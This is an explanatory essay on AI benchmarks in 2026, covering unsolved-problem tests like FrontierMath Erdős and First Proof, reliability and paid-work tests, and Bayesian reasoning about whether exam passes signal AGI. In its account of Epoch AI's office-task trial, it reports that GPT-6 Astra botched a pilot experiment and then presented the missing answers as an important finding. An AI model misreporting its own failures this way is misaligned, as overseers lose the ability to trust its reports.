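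Work by Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind helps to explain why a low starting score buys limited time. They placed about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a number for its capability. Each benchmark has one for its difficulty and another for its slope, which is how steeply scores rise once models are good enough to answer some of the questions. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, near zero for weak models and near 100% for strong ones, and the test can compare models only in between. A standard formula for such a curve is:

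score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With this formula, a score rises from 10% to 90% when capability increases by 4.4 ÷ slope units. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, in data up to November 2025. At that rate, a benchmark with a slope of 4, for example, would go from 10% to 90% in about 22 months, and one with a slope of 8 in about 11. Making every question one unit harder would delay the rise by about 20 months but would not slow it. During the delay, the models would all score near zero, so the test would not be much use for comparing them.

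To make scores rise more slowly, a test needs questions that vary widely in how hard they are for AI, which is hard to arrange in advance. Claude Fable 5 scored equally well on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and the benchmark's easier tiers, which shows that how hard people find a question can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

Combining many benchmarks can make it possible to rank models even after individual tests no longer separate them. Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks in this way. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so each two-point gap is around seven weeks of progress. But the index can only separate the best models if some of its benchmarks still do, and good new benchmarks may be getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)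 report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

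## Tests made of problems nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems has no answer key that could leak or be wrong. Epoch AI built two such tests in 2026, and a group of mathematicians built a similar one, First Proof, from problems they had solved but not yet published. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős came out in September, GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of its 68 problems. By the end of October, 17 had solutions. In November, a mathematician and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a more famous problem than any in these tests.

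### What a new test has to give up

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who declared the usual kind of reasoning test obsolete in May 2026, suggested that a new test must give up at least one of four features: a text-only format, short tasks, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that human experts can solve.

Using pictures is still an easy way to make a test hard. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled all the parts, and asked models which step of the manual first uses each part. The best models got about 40%, while people seemed to need well under half an hour for the task. Longer tasks may become easy sooner. On one test of keeping track of very long texts, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models scored less than 40%. Burnham suspects that playing many card games in a row, and improving along the way as people do, would still be difficult for models.

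If test designers give up easy grading, they need people to judge the answers. Burnham suggests relying on judges who already do similar work. In 2025, for example, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for students' solutions. Designers can also use problems that no human has solved. Mathematics is well suited to such tests because people can often check a solution they could not have found.

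### Solutions that a program can check

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems on 27 January 2026 with 14 unsolved problems. The solution to each is hard to find, but a specially written program, called a verifier, can check it. One problem, added in February, is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, but finding such a grid is much harder because there are far too many possible grids to try.

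Mathematicians proposed the problems and rated how important a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They guessed that the person best placed to solve a given problem would need from a week to ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving it. At first, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think could solve only easier versions of the problems. When given the actual problems, they sometimes identified the problem as unsolved and stopped working on it.

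The first solution came in March. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it and failed. Three other models then solved it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's tests. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and planned to write up the solution for publication.

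In July Epoch AI removed this problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That may well be right, since according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even a moderately interesting problem should be at least ten years old, and this one was seven. But Epoch AI had published the ratings and its caveats in advance partly so that critics could not accuse it of changing its standards later, and removing the first problem that an AI solved weakens that defence.

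Verifiers can be wrong too. When Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems in July, it dropped two because their verifiers might have missed a correct solution. One was about recognising knots that come undone if the string passes through itself once, and Epoch had used it in the launch announcement as its example of a breakthrough.

It can also be hard to say whether people or AI solved a problem. In August a team found a polynomial with a rare kind of symmetry known as M23, solving a problem that Epoch AI had rated a major advance. One team member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human reasoning and the AI's, so Epoch AI credited humans. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found with two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, quotes Alpöge calling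 the work "weekend fun". In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people had solved by directing an AI but probably could not have solved without it.

Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores for Open Problems. It retires each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. Models tested in different months may therefore face different lists. Epoch AI roughly guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution, or none small enough to check. If 20 of the 50 were impossible, even a perfect AI could solve only 30, and nobody could tell that it had reached the limit. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the editorial board that Epoch AI appointed, accepts that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

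### Proofs that mathematicians grade

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which a simple verifier cannot check, so First Proof relies on people to do it. Its problems come from mathematicians' own research, and the contributors have kept their proofs off the internet. Because they have already proved the results, every problem has a solution, which Open Problems cannot guarantee.

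The first round, in February 2026, had ten problems, which *First Proof* (2026) announced. The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form and gave anyone a week to work on the problems before releasing the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best, solving about half. But the organisers did no formal grading and found some of the AI proofs nearly impossible to check. They also could not always tell how much people had helped, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

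For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the AI systems themselves. They gave each system ten new problems and collected what it had written within 24 hours. Thirty specialists then graded the 39 solutions, which were labeled with code names, and two or three of them read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

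On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems passed. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. The counts are uncertain because some proofs were borderline. ProofCouncil, built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, uses the same ChatGPT model but lets it consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it is stuck.

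The referees also found faults that a final-answer exam would miss. The AI proofs tended to spell out routine steps but give too little detail on the hardest ones, and they sometimes cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof from the contributor's earlier paper, and several solutions borrowed the paper's wording without citing it. But one system solved a problem about random processes with a new method that impressed the referees.

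Before choosing the ten problems, Abouzaid and colleagues also tried several standard models on the candidates, with a limit of 30 minutes. No model solved any of the ten. This screening resembles HLE's, but wrong answers are less likely because a specialist refereed each human proof. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, much as FrontierMath accepted money from OpenAI, but First Proof disclosed its donations alongside the results. Its contributors had to agree not to work for AI companies during the project.

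By the third round, in October, the best system solved nearly everything. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results:

| System | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (uses Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize (open weights) | 0 |

Each proof received a score from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or higher counted as correct. Submitting nothing scored zero, so a system could score higher by skipping a problem than by giving referees a bad proof to read. Siege skipped five problems and solved three of the five it attempted.

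These results cannot show how much ProofCouncil improved between June and October. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because the problems and the scoring changed. With only ten problems, a single proof moves a score by ten points. More problems would help, but referees would have to read every system's proof for each added problem. For the second round, they met at Harvard for two days.

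### Proofs that a computer can check

FrontierMath Erdős uses the proof checker Lean, instead of referees, to check solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed it partly in response to Terence Tao, who had complained that most evidence of AI solving open problems did not come from controlled experiments. Companies announced successes but not failures, and often left out what the attempts cost and how much people had helped.

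Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 for the test from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He considered these the most interesting and difficult, and a human who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, and the second has a slightly smaller largest member. Repeated doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large the set. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some set of n numbers has a largest member below that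 fraction of 2ⁿ.

In the standard test, a model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has Lean, mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. The model must prove or disprove the exact statement it receives, and a separate program rechecks every step.

Astra settled 2 of the 68 problems (3%). Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings, and it settled five problems in all:

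| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra settled problems 74 and 126 every time, so its 3% score was not luck. The whole set of attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each problem settled. Extra money seems to have helped only a little. In the standard run, Astra's actual prices were about twice what the testers had assumed, so it could spend roughly $550 per problem. This brought one more solution, to problem 1, but the testers left that solution out of the official score. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none of them.

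Requiring proofs in Lean may make models look worse at mathematics than they are, because a model has to translate its proof into Lean and sometimes build up background theory that a human author would cite. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another of Erdős's problems, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what Erdős meant. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and although Bloom reviewed them, Epoch AI says errors may remain.

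By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The count includes anyone's solution at any cost, so it is not a score for one model. Astra had failed on 12 of those 17, and nothing in its repeated attempts suggested that they would be solved within two months.

Later models may be trained on the published solutions. Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training ended and compare models on the rest. But if it leaves out all 17, Astra's score drops from 3% to 0%, because both of the problems it solved are among them. The remaining 51 problems may also be harder on average, so the test may be less useful for comparing models other than the very best.

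### How long famous problems lasted in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Dan Romik, another member of Epoch AI's editorial board, predicted that AI would prove at least one dramatic result within a year. He expected any such results to be fairly short, and mostly counterexamples or rare mathematical objects. The first prediction soon came true, but the second did not.

In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described the Riemann hypothesis as too unapproachable for most serious mathematicians ever to attempt. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Anthropic had let Claude try it, and Claude improved on a related, decades-old result. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that staff told Claude to "believe in yourself" after a first run failed. Claude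 then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. One 199-page paper proved that the function has no zeros in a quarter of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the whole hypothesis, about three months after the magazine called it unapproachable. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent, a calculation on a grid of numbers, needs an enormous number of additions and multiplications when the grid is large.

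None of these proofs came from a test with a fixed protocol, though OpenAI's October release included some of the missing information. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The company counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which would be about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. An earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%, possibly on an easier selection, so the rate depends heavily on which problems are counted. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, contrary to Romik's forecast.

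OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three.

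*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks a broader list of open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December. Before that, about 1% were solved each year. If 32% of the remaining problems were solved every six months, half of them would be solved in about 11 months and 90% in about three years. A test made of such problems would then last longer than FrontierMath's Tier 4, where scores passed 90% after 14 months. But the rate could rise as models improve, or fall because the remaining problems are harder.

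Binder's list shows which problems AI solved, but not how many attempts the companies made or how much the failures cost. For nine successful solutions with usable data, Binder estimates that the computing cost an average of $110 each. Translating a proof into Lean cost about $940. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that many proofs would exceed FrontierMath Erdős's $300 limit, mainly because of the translation into Lean. The average excludes the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Binder estimates that this solution cost $2.7 million, or 9,000 times the limit, so a model limited to $300 would probably have failed on a problem that AI could already solve.

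## Whether passing a fixed exam can signal AGI

A high score on one fixed exam is weak evidence that AGI is near, because models with obvious gaps in their abilities keep getting high scores. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and the newsletter Latent Space reported that one of OpenAI's leaders said AGI was here. The following month, Epoch AI published the results of trying Astra on 11 tasks from its own daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back Astra's work on every task.

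### Simple questions, answered every time

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test whose name plays on that of Humanity's Last Exam. The paper of the same name (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 short questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

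The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly every time over repeated attempts. The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt, but passed only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families, averaging 85.8%. One weaker model passed 18.6% of the families.

The five top models rarely lacked the ability to answer, since all of them scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. Passing a family required 16 correct answers, from four attempts at each of four variants. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would pass only 61% of the families (0.97^16). The real average was well above that, so the mistakes must cluster in certain families.

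Most of the mistakes involve pictures. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

These scores don't measure how often models fail simple questions in general. DeepMind's researchers started from AI mistakes posted on social media, and they built a family of questions around a new one only if failing it would look absurd. At least one of five existing models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is much looser than HLE's, which kept only questions that nearly every model failed. Even if each of the five models answered a question correctly 97% of the time, there would be a 46% chance of at least one mistake in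 the 20 attempts.

The scoring rule is so strict that a person who slipped at random on one answer in fifty would pass only 72% of the families. Failing a few families doesn't show that a model is less reliable than a person. The clustering matters more, because it points to particular things the models do badly.

Small error rates also matter more when a model works alone. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, a job with 23 steps will go wrong more than half the time, unless the model notices and fixes its mistakes.

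### Paid work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made HLE, also run a test called the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans, that freelancers completed for paying clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

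When the test came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or 38. By comparison, Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4.

Some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index probably came from better test conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual limit.

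Some of the failures are easy to miss at a quick look. One project called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

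A low score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't mean that AI fails at all paid work. The projects lean heavily towards design, video and 3D modelling, because judges must be able to see or hear the result. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared it with two other tests of professional work:

| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | Reports, spreadsheets and emails from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
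| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | Banking, consulting and law, among many irrelevant files | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual | 29 hours | 4% |

The scores don't measure quite the same thing. GDPval's 74% is the share of tasks on which experts judged the AI's work at least as good as a professional's, while in APEX-Agents an AI grades the work against a list of required facts. The APEX-Agents tasks were also adjusted to make them harder for models. Even so, the range from 4% to 74% suggests that doing paid work is not a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

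The length of a task doesn't explain the differences either. Models did better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on the two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents. Within the Remote Labor Index, they were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

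Brand and Burnham argue that even a near-perfect score on all three tests would not mean that AI could replace whole professions. Each task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary information, except what a web search can supply. An employee usually has to find out what a client wants, ask colleagues for missing facts and respond to criticism. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores this well to change these jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, where people now spend more time delegating and checking.

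Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work includes more of this mess. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded six models by the standards that apply to the institute's staff. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

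Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even these two models, which lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, fell short of the staff standard in a later round. The test was small and covered one unusual workplace, but much of the work there is coding and data analysis, the models' best-known strengths.

### What exam scores predicted about the economy

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI had expected progress on GPQA to change the economy much more than it did, and he thinks GDPval has disappointed in a similar way. In his view, OpenAI wanted GDPval to be an early indicator of automation, but productivity statistics have not kept up with its scores.

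His colleague Greg Burnham disagreed with him on Epoch AI's podcast. Burnham accepts that people expected too much of benchmarks, but says rising scores did come before something very large. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and AI companies' revenue is growing quickly. The investment is weak evidence for his view, because investors were partly reacting to the scores. The revenue is better evidence, since customers are less likely to keep paying for a product just because it does well on exams.

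They also disagreed about Winograd schemas, the ambiguous sentences that once appeared on a checklist for AGI. Adamczewski doubted that AI would have had much effect if progress had stopped when models mastered the schemas. Burnham replied that even if AI had never gone beyond GPT-4's level, computers that can use ordinary language would still have been among the decade's most important technologies.

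Hong and colleagues suggest another reason the economy lags behind the scores. If an AI's report meets 65% of the requirements, someone still has to find and fix everything wrong with it. An employer can hand over the whole task only when the work is nearly always acceptable. A score could therefore rise from 20% to 80% with little economic effect, and the next few points could matter a great deal. If so, a small economic effect at first doesn't prove that a test measured the wrong thing.

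### The argument against a fixed canary

The argument against treating any fixed exam as an early sign of AGI is that an exam tests only a limited kind of task. Developers can improve a model at that kind of task without improving it equally at everything else, so a model can pass the exam without having the general ability the exam was supposed to reveal.

Existing exams sample a limited kind of task. Every HLE question has a definite answer, and its writer has already defined the problem and supplied what is needed to solve it. Phan and colleagues accept this limit and don't regard a high score alone as a sign of AGI. Burnham thinks the only safe conclusion from a high score is that the model can do similar tasks. Adamczewski points out that it is very hard to say which tasks count as similar. Most of the tasks people care about lie between answering a new GPQA-style chemistry question,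 which surely counts, and running a chemistry laboratory, which surely doesn't.

A fixed exam doesn't have to be this narrow, though. Burnham thinks someone could combine many different benchmarks into one enormous test that covered most of what people do. The obstacle is practical, since the test would need a huge number of tasks and cost a great deal. Anyone who says that no fixed test could ever signal AGI needs a further argument against a test like that.

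Developers can also make models better at a particular kind of task without cheating. They buy or build large collections of training problems, and Burnham notes that one of these may closely resemble a secret test because it is hard to think of a truly original task. He considers the ARC-AGI puzzles somewhat "bench-maxed", meaning that companies have trained models specifically to do well on them. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026) argues that HLE has likewise become a target, so higher scores show only that models have got better at its kind of question.

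It is much less certain how much of the progress on HLE or FrontierMath came from training on similar problems, because held-out sets can't detect that kind of training.

Chess is the clearest historical example of a test that a computer passed without general intelligence. Many people once thought a computer would need general intelligence to beat the best human players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Burnham thinks most of the proposed signs of AGI were fairly sensible but counts this one as a failure.

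François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has argued since 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough examples. He would instead measure how efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to both it and its developers. His tests are meant to measure this with puzzles that require very little knowledge. But models have now almost mastered ARC-AGI-3 as well, at least when they use memory features built by their developers, and ARC Prize did not claim that this was AGI.

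The argument shows that passing a fixed exam doesn't prove general ability, but passing may still be evidence of it. Whether it is depends on how often skills carry over from one kind of task to another, and how likely a less general system would be to pass.

### Whether skills spread from one test to another

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which we wouldn't expect if their skills were unrelated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale and got a plausible ranking of models. They say that one number oversimplifies a model's capability, but the method would hardly have worked if each benchmark had measured a separate skill.

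The gaps between fields are also smaller than they may seem. Lee reported that Astra scores six points lower in software engineering than in mathematics on Epoch AI's index. If the two fields' scales are comparable, that is only about five months of progress at the recent rate.

AI models have also improved quickly on tasks outside the usual exams. The best models used to struggle with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but Epoch AI reported that within six months they were winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The models' success on the Remote Labor Index also rose sharply over roughly the same period as their exam scores.

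Scores that rise together don't prove that learning one skill produced the others. The same pattern would appear if a company trained its models separately for mathematics, programming, games and design. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it more broadly. Burnham raises the same doubt about coding agents. They are useful for many tasks that public benchmarks don't cover, but perhaps only because companies train them on many tasks that outsiders never see.

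Burnham suggests keeping two very different tests secret, for example one of dull office work and one of video games, and checking whether scores on both rise at the same time. If they did, general ability would explain the rise more naturally than training for each test. He admits that a company might still happen to buy training tasks that resemble one of them.

Adamczewski is more doubtful. He suspects that the ability to cope with new tasks consists of many separate abilities, so a model that quickly learns a new video game may still do poorly as an office temp. He also doesn't find the term AGI very useful, because AI's abilities are so uneven and it could transform the economy before it can do everything people do. He would rather decide which abilities matter most and test those directly. He is interested, for example, in how much AI speeds up AI research. A test of that could give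 a useful warning even if nobody agreed on what AGI was.

### How much a pass should change our minds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it possible to say how much a pass is worth:

P(AGI | pass) = P(AGI) × P(pass | AGI) ÷ P(pass)

P(AGI) is the probability, before the test, that a system is AGI. P(pass | AGI) is the probability that it would pass if it were AGI, and P(pass) is the overall probability that it would pass, whether or not it is AGI.

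To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are AGI. An AGI passes the test 95% of the time, and any other system passes 5% of the time. Then 95 of the AGIs pass, along with 45 of the other 900 systems. Of the 140 that pass, 95 are AGI, so a pass raises the probability that a system is AGI from 10% to 68%.

If half of the ordinary systems can pass, 450 of them do, along with the same 95 AGIs. A pass now raises the probability only to 17%. The next table shows how the result depends on this one assumption:

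| Chance that a system short of AGI passes | Probability of AGI after a pass | Probability of AGI after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

Passing an exam is strong evidence of AGI only if systems short of AGI would probably fail it. The exams of 2024 and 2025 turned out not to meet this condition. Fable 5 solved nearly nine-tenths of FrontierMath's hardest problems but could not do acceptable work on five-sixths of the freelance projects. If a system with that record is not AGI, then systems short of AGI can pass FrontierMath.

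Passing a test signals AGI only if the weakest system that could pass it would already have to be general. AI usually improves step by step, so the first system to pass a test has often only just become able to do so. It was hard to know in advance whether an exam would meet this condition. In 2024, someone could reasonably have argued that problems which take specialists days would require general intelligence, but people had made the same argument about chess.

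A failure, by contrast, is informative if an AGI would probably pass. HLE may not meet this condition, because it includes very obscure facts and perhaps a quarter of its answer keys are wrong. Suppose an AGI had only a 50% chance of scoring above some high mark, such as 80%, while other systems had a 5% chance. A lower score would reduce the probability of AGI from 10% to 5.5%. In the table, where an AGI almost always passes, a failure reduces it to 0.6% under the same 5% assumption.

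Passing a test is a necessary sign of AGI if every AGI would pass, so failing rules AGI out. It is a sufficient sign if only an AGI would pass. Passing Humanity's First Exam comes fairly close to being a necessary sign, if one allows a few slips, because it is hard to imagine a system that can do most human intellectual work but can't reliably count mugs. Nobody would treat passing it as proof of AGI, because many children could pass much of it.

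Passing FrontierMath is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. A system could do most jobs without research-level mathematics, and Fable 5 can do the mathematics but not most freelance projects. Passing a test made of unsolved problems is even less necessary, since an AI as able as most human experts would fail it.

Even when failing an exam rules out AGI today, it is weak evidence of how soon AGI will come. Texas A&M University (2026) presented HLE in February as a sign of how much knowledge remained uniquely human and how far AI still had to go. Less than two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on the exam without tools.

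### Is AGI here, or only near?

Passing a canary exam is meant to be a sign that AGI is near, which is a weaker claim than that the system passing it is AGI. A narrow system's pass could be such a sign if it made rapid progress elsewhere more likely. Judging the strength of that sign requires comparing how likely a pass would be if AGI were coming soon with how likely it would be otherwise.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years. They think models have an 80% chance of passing a certain exam by the end of 2026 if AGI is that close, and a 40% chance if it isn't. A pass by then would raise their estimate for AGI from 30% to 46%, and the lack of one would lower it to 12.5%. If they instead thought a pass was likely either way, with chances of 80% and 75%, a pass would raise their estimate only to 31%.

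How informative an exam result is depends on what people had forecast. Phan and colleagues thought that models might soon pass 50% on HLE, but did not think that alone would signal AGI. Anyone who agreed with them on both points had little reason to change their view of AGI when a model passed 50% in the spring of 2026. Models solved FrontierMath's hardest problems much sooner than most mathematicians had predicted, so that result was more informative to them. It mainly showed how fast AI was learning mathematics, though it could reasonably have made them less confident in their other forecasts too.

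### Using many tests

Passing several tests can be much stronger evidence of AGI than passing one, but only if a system that passes one could still easily fail the others. Suppose an AGI would pass each of three tests with 95% probability, and a system that is not an AGI would pass each with 30%. If the initial probability that a system is an AGI is 10%, one pass raises it to 26%. Three passes raise it to 78% if the results are independent within each kind of system. If any system that passes one test always passes all three, the probability stays at 26%.

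GPQA, HLE and FrontierMath mostly consist of self-contained questions with short answers, so passing all three is little more evidence of AGI than passing one. The Remote Labor Index, Humanity's First Exam and Epoch AI's office tasks have exposed different weaknesses. In 2026, requiring high scores on all six tests would have avoided the false alarm that came from looking only at FrontierMath.

A broad set of tests could also give a warning that doesn't depend on a pass mark. Ho and colleagues used their combined scale to look for changes in the speed of progress, and in simulated data they could reliably detect a doubling of that speed within two to three months. If AI began to improve itself quickly, such a speedup might show up before anyone agreed that a particular system was AGI. But a scale built only from exams would still miss progress in abilities that exams don't test.

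### Replacing the questions

Test makers can also replace questions as models learn to answer them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If they had kept it as a twelfth task, weighted equally with the others, and the leaders had earned full marks on it, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. Google DeepMind has invited the public to find new everyday questions that models get wrong. The contest runs until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes.

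If a test's questions are replaced with new ones of the same kind and difficulty, as when a driving test uses a new route, a pass means what it meant before. Replacing the questions prevents memorisation, but developers can still train AI systems on similar ones.

If an exam's new questions are harder because models passed the old ones, a score of 60% this year and 60% next year mean different things. The revised exam is a new test with the old name. Someone who said that passing the first version would signal AGI should admit that the prediction failed or explain what was wrong with the test. Otherwise the claim can never be proved false, since there will always be a harder version to wait for.

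If a test's makers keep removing the questions that models answer correctly, its scores may stay low however capable the models become. A low score would then reflect how the makers choose questions more than how far away AGI is.

Chollet's solution is to keep the rule fixed and let the questions change. When ARC Prize reported o3's results in December 2024, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, a series of harder puzzle tests can serve as a single warning sign of AGI, which comes when nobody can write the next test. Burnham, only half joking, described this as AGI arriving with ARC-AGI-6 and thought the idea plausible.

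This rule would be difficult to apply because the result depends on how hard people look for failures. Finding none in a three-week contest for merchandise would mean much less than finding none after thousands of well-paid people had searched for a year. The rule may also be too strict. Optical illusions fool people who are good at their jobs, and an AI could have harmless blind spots that a determined searcher would always find. But the rule is also too lenient, because tasks that are easy for ordinary people don't include the days of skilled work in the Remote Labor Index.

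Test makers could deal with part of this by paying people to find everyday questions that the best model repeatedly gets wrong, and publishing the average time each question takes to find. A rise from ten minutes to several weeks would show real progress, and the figures would be comparable from year to year even though every question was new. The searchers would have to be equally skilled each time and use the same tools, since a better AI might help them find failures faster.
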